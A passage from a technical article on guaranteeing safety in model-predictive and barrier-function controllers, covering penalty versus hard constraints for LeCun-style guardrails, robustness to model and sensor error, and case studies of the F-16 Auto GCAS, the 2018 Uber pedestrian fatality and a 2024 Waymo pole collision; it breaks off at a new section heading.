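Missing every acceptable plan is more serious, and sampling planners are prone to it. These planners draw many action sequences at random, run the world model on each and keep the best. Only 3 of the cart's 27 plans were acceptable, so a planner that drew 10 at random would miss them all 31 percent of the time. In longer problems, acceptable plans can be far rarer. Adding the shifted plan to the random ones takes almost no extra computation and ensures that the planner has at least one acceptable candidate, as long as the theorem's conditions hold.

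Computing time is often the tightest limit. MPC first became popular in the process industries, where, as Keviczky notes, hours can pass between control updates, but a small drone has to replan many times a second on a light onboard computer. In *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation*, Benders, Köhler and colleagues (2024) split the work between a planning layer and a layer that tracks the plan, which let their quadrotor plan five times as far ahead. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), an external computer plans where a robot dog should put its feet, while a trained policy follows the latest targets 50 times a second. The robot stays upright even when the planner is late, but it may not avoid an obstacle, because that depends on the late plan.

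The proof also provides a backup. If the solver crashes, runs out of time or returns a bad plan, the controller carries out the next action of the last good plan. When that plan ends, it switches to κ. If the cart's planner fails after the first second of "coast, brake, brake," the controller brakes twice and the cart stops at 2 meters.

With a stored plan, safety no longer depends on the solver. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a simple program can run the world model forward once and test each condition. Engineers could let a neural network propose the plans and keep the guarantee if the checker is correct, the world model is exact and the controller starts with a valid plan.

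### The predictive safety filter

The same machinery can supervise another controller. A *predictive safety filter* keeps all the conditions of the MPC problem but replaces the cost with

(u(0) − proposed action)²

If some acceptable plan begins with the proposed action, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it changes the action as little as it can so that an acceptable plan begins with it. The plan into S has to remain possible, but Wabersich and colleagues stress that the machine need not follow the rest of it, because the filter finds a new plan at the next step.

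Suppose the proposed action is always to coast at 4 meters per second. The filter uses steps of 0.1 seconds, a horizon of 0.9 seconds, and a terminal set of states at rest. It lets the cart coast while the wall is at least 2 meters away, because the cart will still have 1.6 meters to stop in after the next step. At 1.9 meters, it brakes at 1.25 meters per second squared. The CBF filter with γ = 1 started braking at 5.6 meters. The predictive filter interferes less but leaves almost no room for error, and Wabersich and colleagues list the lack of built-in robustness among its weaknesses.

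The main advantage of a predictive filter is that nobody has to compute the whole safe set, because the filter searches only for one plan from the present state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moving the work from before deployment to the moment of action. It also describes a variant that needs less computation, *model predictive shielding*, which simulates a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The drawback of a predictive filter is that engineers don't know the safe set in advance and can test a state only by trying to solve the problem there. A disturbance can also push the machine into a state with no acceptable plan. Engineers usually handle this by letting the solver relax the constraints at a penalty, which produces an action but doesn't guarantee safety.

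### Results on robot arms

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a terminal set on a seven-joint robot arm that had to carry a payload while avoiding an obstacle. The arm has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. That is far too many to compute the Hamilton–Jacobi value function on a grid, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. They required the network's output to be slightly above zero at the end of every plan.

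In ten hardware trials, the arm stayed safe 80 percent of the time with this terminal constraint, 30 percent with ordinary MPC, and 40 percent with a filter that corrected actions one at a time. Ten trials are few, but the results suggest the terminal constraint helped a good deal.

The researchers prove that their method is recursively feasible if the value function is exact and the arm starts in the safe set. A failure rate of 20 percent on the hardware is compatible with this theorem for three reasons. The value function was a learned approximation, so the arm could end a plan in a state that the network wrongly rated as safe. The model of the payload was slightly off, so the arm did not arrive exactly where the planner predicted. The problem was also nonconvex, and the solver, which worked through a series of simplified versions of it, was not guaranteed to find an acceptable plan.

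Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, came closer to meeting the conditions. Their robot arm followed a trained policy while it sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. A filter checked up to a thousand times a second that the arm could follow the next part of its path and then stop safely. If the check failed, the arm used the last stopping motion that had passed. The check allowed for measurement errors and for any movement by the person within set limits on speed and acceleration, so the proof did not need exact predictions. The researchers recorded no safety violations with the filter, while the policy alone was unsafe 56 percent of the time.

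The arm's terminal set needed no neural network, because the safety rules for the arm count a complete stop as safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the backup maneuver for the F-16 had to be a turn.

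## Is a guardrail cost the same as a hard constraint?

The proof of recursive feasibility requires hard constraints. LeCun's formula instead adds the guardrail costs to the task cost, so the planner can still choose a plan that breaches a guardrail if the plan does the task well enough. If a delivery robot's total cost rises by 1 for each second of delay and by 5 for crossing a flower bed, the robot will cross whenever that saves more than five seconds.

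### One limit and two penalties

A robot moves along a line. Its task cost is (x − 1)², which is smallest at x = 1, but it may not go beyond x = 0. With the hard constraint x ≤ 0, the best position is exactly 0.

Now replace the constraint with a quadratic penalty of weight w, which is zero in the allowed region and wx² beyond it. The planner minimizes

(x − 1)² + wx²

The slope of this sum is 2(x − 1) + 2wx, which is zero at x = 1/(1 + w). The robot therefore always stops past the limit, by 0.1 if the weight is 9 and by 0.01 if it is 99. The penalty's slope is zero at the limit, so a small step across adds almost no penalty while still reducing the task cost. The same is true of any smooth penalty that is zero throughout the allowed region.

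With a linear penalty, wx, the slope beyond the limit is 2(x − 1) + w. If w is 2 or more, the slope is positive everywhere beyond the limit, so the robot stops at exactly 0. If w is 1, it stops at 0.5.

But that weight works only for this goal. If the goal moves to x = 10, the linear penalty of weight 2 lets the robot go to 9.

| Method | Final position, goal at 1 | Final position, goal at 10 |
|---|---|---|
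| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 99 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Linear penalty, weight 20 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers use penalties of both kinds. According to *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019), MPC designers commonly replace state constraints with penalties, which are often quadratic.

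### How large the weight must be

Let p(b) be the lowest task cost the planner can reach if it may exceed the limit by b. For the goal at 1,

p(b) = (1 − b)² = 1 − 2b + b²

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the rate at which p falls as b starts to grow from zero, here 2. It measures how much the task would gain from a slightly looser limit. In a convex problem, p never falls faster than it does at the start, so

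p(b) ≥ p(0) − λb

Adding a linear penalty wb gives a total of at least p(0) + (w − λ)b, where p(0) is the cost of the best plan that keeps to the limit. If w is greater than λ, every violation raises the total above p(0), but if w is less than λ, a small violation lowers the total below p(0). A penalty is *exact* if minimizing the total gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state that with several constraints, the weight must exceed the largest of their multipliers for the penalty to be exact.

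For nonconvex problems, Han and Mangasarian's *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* gives a local result, which compares a plan only with similar plans. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a flower bed 4 meters wide or take another street, which adds 30 seconds. Driving a little way into the bed and back out saves no time, so the multiplier for the street route is zero and any positive penalty weight is enough for the local result. But crossing the whole bed saves 30 seconds, so the penalty must exceed 7.5 seconds per meter to prevent it.

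The multiplier also changes with the task and the starting state. In the example it is twice the distance from the limit to the goal, so no single weight is large enough for every goal. Jerez and colleagues note that an MPC designer needs a weight above the largest multiplier over all starting states from which the hard-constrained problem has a solution. In general nobody knows that number in advance, so designers tune the weight by trial. Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000) proposes a way to calculate a sufficient weight for linear systems, but the method must check every combination of constraints that could be active at once.

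Giving the guardrail cost an enormous weight is not a complete solution either. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) points out that beyond some weight the computer can no longer detect changes in the original cost, so the task effectively drops out of the calculation.

Engineers can test a weight for a single-task factory controller over the plant's normal range. A general-purpose agent gets new tasks from its users, and a user who describes a task as ten times more important may raise the task cost tenfold, which raises the multiplier tenfold too. Designers could limit this by restricting the task cost. For example, if the robot's cost were its distance to the goal instead of the squared distance, the multiplier would be 1 for every goal beyond the limit, and a weight of 2 would always be enough.

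### When no acceptable plan exists

Hard constraints have a practical drawback. The cart in the earlier example is 1.4 meters from the wall and needs 1.6 meters to stop. No plan meets the constraint, so the solver reports failure and returns no action. The cart should still brake, because full braking reduces the crash speed from 4 to 1.4 meters per second.

The standard fix adds a *slack variable*, s, which is the amount by which a plan exceeds a limit. The condition "distance ≥ 0" becomes "distance ≥ −s," with s ≥ 0, and the planner adds ws to the cost, where w is a weight. For the cart, the smallest possible slack is 0.2 meters, and only full braking achieves it, so the planner brakes fully if w is large enough. Limits on the actions usually stay hard, because a penalty doesn't change the maximum braking force.

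This repair can invalidate other proofs. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, explain that if the planner may also relax the condition on where a plan ends, the plan's last state can lie outside the region where the terminal controller works. Even if the controller does work there, the slack penalties can stop the total cost from falling at each step. Their method relaxes the end condition only partly, to a larger set of states in which the terminal controller still respects the action limits. This restores the proof of stability for linear systems, and with a large enough linear penalty, the planner behaves like the hard-constrained one whenever it can meet all the constraints.

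*Priority ordering* requires no weight. The planner first finds the smallest violation any plan can achieve, then picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those with that violation. If a fully acceptable plan exists, the smallest violation is zero, so the result is the same as with a hard constraint. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, prove that, for linear models with quadratic costs, a linear penalty approaches this behavior as its weight grows without limit. They also show how to compute the limiting controller directly, without choosing a very large weight.

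Designers still have to decide how to measure a violation. Suppose a robot arm can't avoid both a person and a vase. If the planner adds up all violations, it will move 2 centimeters into the person's clearance to avoid moving 10 centimeters into the vase's. Ranking the constraints prevents this, because the planner minimizes the violation for the person before it considers the vase. An older method drops the constraints for the first part of the plan and enforces them from the earliest moment it can. Falsone and colleagues warn that this can allow large violations before then.

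A designer can also keep the constraints hard and program a *fallback action*, such as full braking, for when the solver finds no plan that satisfies them. The stored plan from the previous step may no longer be safe after an unexpected push, so the fallback has to be reasonable in states that no theorem covers.

### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, has its own version of a safety constraint. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), each state and action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to

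maximize the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers choose. (Totals usually give later steps less weight.) The limit applies to an average over many runs. If d is 25, a policy that causes no cost in 19 runs out of 20 and a cost of 250 in the other averages 12.5 and satisfies the constraint.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that such limits suit battery use or wear and tear but not collisions with people. A limit of zero is different because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A CMDP with d = 0 therefore expresses a hard constraint in principle.

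Training with a cost limit of zero did not eliminate violations in tests by Wagner and colleagues. They trained their own method and about ten established ones on simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, then counted the episodes without violations. In one task, where a simple robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards, the share of these episodes ranged from 15 to 88 percent across methods. The safest method earned a negative reward, while their own method reached 68 percent with a positive reward. When they raised the limit for the established methods to 15, the robots on the easier tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward.

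Newer methods reduce violations but don't always eliminate them. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in 0.48 percent of episodes (about one in 200) on a task with a simulated car, compared with 6.56 percent for a competing method that earned slightly more reward.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a fixed penalty carries over from one task to another. The benchmark has eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. One method subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Another adjusted the weight during training, raising it when the average cost was over the limit and lowering it when it was under. Both methods were safe on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level. At the hardest level, the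 fixed weight was safe on two tasks and the adjustable weight was safe on all eight, though its rewards were low. This is a loose standard of safety, because in tasks that add a cost of 1 for each time step outside a permitted area, a robot could spend 24 steps outside in every episode and still pass.

A planner can have the same weakness if its world model predicts several possible futures and it minimizes the average guardrail cost. A plan with a 1 percent chance of a cost of 1,000, and no cost otherwise, then scores the same as a plan that always has a cost of 10.

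### Which kind are LeCun's guardrails?

LeCun's statements about what the system will do suggest hard constraints. In a February 2026 post, which the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "by construction" the system must fulfill its goal and abide by the guardrail constraints. In his Brown slides, he describes accomplishing a task "subject to safety guardrails," and "subject to" is the standard mathematical phrase for a hard constraint.

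LeCun's descriptions of the mechanism suggest that guardrail costs work as penalties. According to Meta AI, the cost module in the 2022 architecture outputs a single number that combines breaches of hard-coded behavioral rules with factors such as wasted energy. In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun calls guardrails "immutable objective terms," which the planner minimizes together with the task objective. A larger term can still outweigh one that is fixed. Yet in the same slides, he writes that guardrail modules "implement constraints" and that minimizing costs "gives guarantees."

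LeCun seems to want to use costs to get the effect of hard constraints. This is difficult because his cost modules are differentiable, and a smooth cost that is zero in every safe state always allows some violation when crossing the limit would lower the task cost. Designers could start the penalty a little before the real limit. In the example, a quadratic penalty of weight 10 that starts at −0.1 stops the robot at exactly 0 when the goal is at 1, but lets it reach 0.82 when the goal is at 10. A cost that rises to infinity at the limit would work for any goal, but it gives the planner no guidance once the system is past the limit.

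Some of LeCun's guardrails have no obvious limit. For a system that plans its answers in a conversation, the MIT slides list factuality, toxicity and style. Toxicity is a score, and someone has to decide how much is too much. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that adding such a score to the task cost can fail for every weight. In their example, the task cost is cos x, the score is sin x, and x lies between 0 and π/2. If the score may not exceed 0.5, the best answer is x = π/6, where the score is exactly 0.5. But minimizing cos x + c·sin x gives a score of 1 for every weight c below 1, and a score of 0 for every weight above 1. Their criticism does not apply to penalties on only the excess over a limit. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because anyone can check a stated limit and raising it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight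 can pass for routine tuning.

If LeCun's guardrails are penalties, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose no cost is negative, the guardrail costs are zero in safe states, and some safe plan has a task cost of 50. A planner that finds the lowest total cost will then never choose a plan whose guardrail costs add up to more than 50, because the safe plan would have a lower total. Designers could rule out predicted breaches by capping the task cost at 100 and assigning a guardrail cost of at least 101 to any breach. However, this requires a sudden jump in the cost, which a search that follows slopes can't detect in advance.

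If the guardrails are hard constraints, no task can outweigh them, and the MPC theorems apply once the designers add a suitable terminal set. LeCun's post doesn't cover what happens when the system can't both fulfill its goal and respect the guardrails, but hard constraints would require it to give up the goal.

Engineers could get this behavior and keep his differentiable costs. The planner would still search with penalties, but a plan checker like the one for MPC would switch to the fallback if any predicted guardrail cost exceeded its limit. Badly chosen weights would then make the system fall back more often, but the checker would still reject any plan with a predicted breach.

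## How much of the guarantee survives an inaccurate model?

A plan checker rejects only the breaches that the world model predicts, so a cart whose brakes are weaker than modeled can still crash, as it did on the wet floor in the first section. Suppose the model assumes braking of 5 meters per second squared, but the worn brakes provide only 4. A cart moving at 4 meters per second that starts to brake 1.6 meters from the wall will hit it at about 1.8 meters per second.

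New measurements can help prevent a crash only if the cart can still brake harder. The CBF filter with γ = 1 starts braking 5.6 meters from the wall. When the worn brakes slow the cart less than expected, the filter commands harder braking, and the cart never reaches the wall. With γ = 4, the filter starts braking at 2.6 meters, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.2 meters per second. The worn brakes invalidate the safety proof in both cases, and the cart with γ = 1 avoids the wall only because its filter happened to start braking early enough to leave a margin.

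### How a small error grows

Prediction errors build up over a long plan, and a short calculation gives a limit on how fast. Let e(k) be the gap between the predicted and the real state after k steps. Suppose the model is wrong by at most ε in any single step, and one step of the dynamics can stretch an existing gap by a factor of at most L. Then

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most ε after one step and ε(1 + L) after two. After k steps,

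e(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply kε. With a one-step error of 1 centimeter, the bound grows as follows.

| L | Largest gap after 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.6 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 11.8 m |

L can be below 1 for systems that settle on their own, such as a pendulum hanging in oil, but it is above 1 for systems that magnify small differences, such as a broom balanced on a hand. A more accurate model helps only a little when L is above 1. With L = 1.1, for example, halving the one-step error lets the planner look about seven steps further before the gap reaches 1.6 meters.

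The formula gives the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. Replanning also resets the gap each time the controller measures the state. But the proof of recursive feasibility uses the whole plan, including the final state, which must lie in the terminal set. If that predicted state could be off by 1.6 meters, the machine may not be able to stop where planned.

### Allowing for the worst case

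A *robust CBF* adds a safety margin to the barrier condition. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Robust Control Barrier Functions From a Controller Design Perspective*, write the general form as

(dh/dt according to the model) − σ ≥ −α(h)

where σ is at least as large as the harm the model error could do to dh/dt. If the error in the rate of change of the state is never more than m, then σ can be m times the slope of h. If the error is a fraction of the action, as with worn brakes, σ grows with the action.

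This term alone isn't enough to keep the cart safe. Suppose the real braking may be up to 20 percent weaker than commanded. At the edge of the old safe set, full braking gives dh/dt = 0 according to the model but −0.2v in the worst case, so no action meets the robust condition. Alan and colleagues warn that a larger σ covers more error but leaves fewer allowed actions. The engineers also have to shrink the safe set by replacing the barrier p − v²/10 with p − v²/8.

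The larger the allowance for error, the more room the cart needs. The table is for a cart 10 meters from the wall, moving at 4 meters per second, with brakes rated at 5 meters per second squared.

| Assumed braking error | Weakest braking (m/s²) | Room needed to stop (m) | Distance the cart may still coast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
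| 80% | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 16 | no safe plan |

In the last row, the planner can't prove that any plan is safe, even though the cart's brakes may be perfect. At 3 meters per second, it could still prove a plan safe, because it would need to allow 9 meters for stopping. A robot with a poor model can therefore often keep its guarantee by moving slowly.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, report that worst-case designs often produce overly cautious control because the engineers' bounds are loose. A bound that is too tight is more dangerous, but even then part of the guarantee may survive. Take a robot without inertia that is supposed to stop at a line, and let h be its distance from the line. If its real speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to δ, an ordinary CBF filter ensures only that

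dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ

This keeps h above −δ/γ. With δ = 0.1 meters per second and γ = 2, the robot goes at most 5 centimeters past the line. Control theorists call this kind of gradual weakening *input-to-state safety*. Engineers can compensate by drawing the line 5 centimeters early, provided the robot can still do what the filter requires when it is past that line.

### Keeping the error inside a tube

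MPC has a robust version called *tube MPC*. The planner makes its plan for an imaginary machine that matches the model exactly, and a second, faster controller continually steers the real machine back toward the imaginary one. The real machine then stays within a certain distance of the plan, as if inside a tube.

The second controller reduces L, say from 1.1 to 0.8. With a one-step error of 1 centimeter, the gap can then never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 centimeters, however long the plan. The engineers tighten every constraint by that amount, so the imaginary machine must stay 5 centimeters farther from each obstacle than the real one has to.

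The proof of recursive feasibility holds again because it is now about the imaginary machine, which the model describes exactly. At each step, the planner can continue the old plan from the imaginary machine's position, even if a gust has pushed the real machine elsewhere in the tube.

Tightening the constraints reduces the space and force available to the planner. A robot 70 centimeters wide has 5 centimeters to spare on each side of an 80-centimeter doorway, so with a 6-centimeter tube it has no acceptable plan for going through, even though it would fit. The planner must also leave some of the machine's force for corrections. If the cart's second controller may need 1 meter per second squared of braking, the planner can use only 4 of the available 5, and the planned stopping distance from 4 meters per second grows from 1.6 to 2 meters.

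### Estimating the error from data

Engineers can avoid some of this caution by measuring the error while the machine runs. If the cart's controller finds after a moment of braking that the brakes deliver 4.6 meters per second squared, give or take 0.1, it can plan with 4.5 instead of 4. The distance it must allow for stopping from 4 meters per second then falls from 2 meters to about 1.8. Alan and colleagues tested this approach in simulations of a pendulum pushed by an unknown periodic force. A filter that estimated the force came closer to the behavior of an ideal filter, which knew the force, than one that assumed the worst case. An adjustable version came closer still.

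These methods need an assumption about how the error changes. An estimate of the brakes' strength is already a little old when the controller uses it, so the engineers have to assume a limit on how fast the brakes can fade.

Other methods learn the model's error from past data. Zhao and colleagues describe using *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give both an estimate and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is large where there is little data, so the safety margin automatically widens there. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, as with conformal prediction, and only if the statistical assumptions are right. According to the review, learning-based methods typically give up some formal assurance to gain flexibility.

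### When the sensors are wrong

All these calculations start from a measured state. Suppose a camera overestimates the cart's distance from the wall by 0.4 meters. If the cart starts braking at a reading of 1.6 meters, it is really 1.2 meters away, and even with perfect brakes it hits the wall at 2 meters per second. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.4 meters, they can have the cart brake at a reading of 2 meters.

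Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this to any system with a CBF. Their filter looks for an action that is safe in every state the sensors might be mistaking for the estimated one. In place of checking all those states, it uses a stricter condition at the estimate:

(dh/dt at the estimated state) − (a + b|u|) ≥ −α(h at the estimated state)

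Both a and b are proportional to the largest possible error in the estimate, and both depend on how sharply the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. The b|u| term makes the condition stricter for stronger actions because an action may have a different effect in the real state than in the estimated one.

Dean and colleagues use this condition to calculate how much perception error a given barrier can tolerate in each state. This gives the vision system's developers a target, but an awkward one, because machine-learning developers usually report an average error, while the proof needs a limit on the error in every state the machine may visit.

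The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, which assumed an error of at most 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

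In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a real Segway. They drove it forward at its top speed of 1 meter per second and required it to stay within 2 meters of its starting position. A camera system estimated its position, and they used separate motion-capture measurements to choose an error bound of 0.4 meters. With the ordinary filter, the real Segway crossed the limit while its estimated position stayed within it. With the robust filter, both stayed within the limit.

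The experiment supports the method, but the proof relied on estimates that may be too low. To calculate the margins, the researchers needed the steepest slope of certain functions, and for some of them they used the steepest slope found at sampled states in simulation. A steeper slope may exist between the samples.

A fixed error bound also works poorly with some sensors. When a robot navigates by camera and motion sensors, its position estimate becomes less certain until the next global position fix. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts the margin as a tracked robot drives. The program samples possible positions around the estimated one, calculates how much the filter's action would differ among them, and sets the margin accordingly. In hardware trials, the robot performed better than with existing robust filters.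 But sampling only approximates the worst case, so this method also gives up a little rigor.

### Planning with a simpler model

Engineers often use an inaccurate model on purpose. A walking robot may have dozens of state variables, too many for most methods of finding a barrier, so a planner may treat it as a point that moves at exactly the commanded speed. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (Cohen, Molnar and Ames, 2024) explains how to make this simplification rigorous. Engineers find a CBF for the simple model and use it to produce safe speed commands. They then prove that a second controller makes the full machine follow those commands closely enough to stay safe.

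The cart shows how close is enough. Treat it as a point whose speed the planner sets directly, and command a speed of γp, where p is the distance to the wall. The point slows as it approaches and never arrives. The real cart has inertia, so its motor closes the gap between actual and commanded speed at some rate k:

v′ = −k(v − γp)

Since p′ = −v, this gives p″ + kp′ + kγp = 0, the equation of a damped spring. If the cart starts at the commanded speed, it approaches the wall without touching it when k is at least 4γ, and hits the wall when k is smaller. For example, with γ = 1, a cart that starts 4 meters away at 4 meters per second is safe if k = 4. If k = 2, it hits the wall after 1.6 seconds at 0.8 meters per second, although under the simple model it would never get there.

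The simple model is therefore safe to use when the motor is at least four times as fast as the barrier, and engineers can check that on a test bench. This is harder to check for a legged robot on loose gravel, where the feet may slip and nobody has an exact equation for the tracking error. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) gives the need for a very accurate model as one reason CBFs are less common in real machines than in control theory research.

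### A system that pulls fighter jets out of dives

The F-16 fighter jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) probably has the best field record of any safety filter of this kind. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

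The system uses a backup maneuver, like the test filter on the modified F-16 described earlier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it locates the aircraft from satellite and inertial navigation data, scans a stored terrain map ahead of it and makes a profile of the highest points. It also keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

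The Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014. By July 2020 it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a high-speed turn and came to while the jet was recovering. These figures are strong evidence that the system works, but they don't give its failure rate.

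Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene because pilots have to fly low and dive steeply for their work. It can wait that long because its model is unusually accurate. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, the recovery is always much the same, and the terrain doesn't change. The system still depends on its position data and its map, and the pilot can override it.

It also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. AFRL attributed about 24 percent of F-16 losses to midair collisions and developed a combined system to prevent them too, which it successfully flight-tested in 2017. But the jets lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions and speeds, so the filter did not have the information needed for protection in every direction.

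### When the model has to predict people

Pedestrians have no data link, but a planner can assume the worst-case movement, as the robot arm in Römer and colleagues' experiment did within limits on the person's speed and acceleration. That worked because the arm could stop quickly. A car moving at 20 meters per second and braking at 7 meters per second squared takes almost 3 seconds to stop, and a person can walk about 4 meters in that time. A car that had to be able to stop for anyone who might step out would have to slow down for every pedestrian within about 4 meters of its lane.

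Developers of self-driving cars therefore predict what people are likely to do. Such predictions failed on the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened.

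The software first assigned each object to a category, then predicted its path from the usual goal of that category and the object's past positions. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the past positions. This is how it classified the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
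|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and unknown | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
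| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no particular goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it had tracked them as pedestrians long enough to observe their speed.

The car was 74 meters from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Even with the software's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, it could have stopped in about 42 meters. The planner didn't brake because the system predicted that nobody would be in the way. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it still planned to steer around the woman, which would have worked if she had been standing still.

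A wider safety margin would not have been practical. A person walking at a normal pace would have covered about 3.5 meters in the 2.5 seconds before the impact, which is most of the width of a lane on that road. A margin that wide would have made the car brake for ordinary traffic beside it. Robust methods work well when the model is roughly right and somebody can bound the remaining error, but here the model was wrong about both what the object was and which direction it was moving.

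The fallback also failed. When the software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as the developers had programmed it to do because they worried about false alarms. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

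Uber relied on the human operator to handle such emergencies, but she had been looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment was a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber made that braking available again. It also changed its software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

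## What if the cost or the safe set is wrong?

Uber's planner acted on a wrong prediction. A planner can also predict perfectly and still do harm if its designers gave it the wrong costs or constraints. The theorems for CBFs and MPC show that a system will stay where h ≥ 0, or that its plans will meet the listed constraints. They don't cover a hazard that the designers left off the list or rated too low. A better solver or a more accurate world model won't fix this, because it only helps the planner find the plan that scores best on the wrong measure.

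### A pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. Its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

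- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score."
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A self-driving car needs some such estimate, or it would brake hard for harmless objects like plastic bags.

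Suppose stopping short of the ideal pickup spot costs 5 and hitting an object costs its damage score. If the pole scores 100, the planner stops short. If it scores 1, the lowest-cost plan hits the pole, and a perfect planner will find it. A hard constraint against hitting anything with a score above 50 wouldn't prevent this, because the pole scores only 1.

Within about two weeks, Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard road edges to the map beside them. The map change keeps the car away from a pole even if the score is wrong again.

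The filing leaves the cause field blank. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Its author asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It may have got through partly because it did no harm until the other three conditions also held.

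### When one rule outranks another

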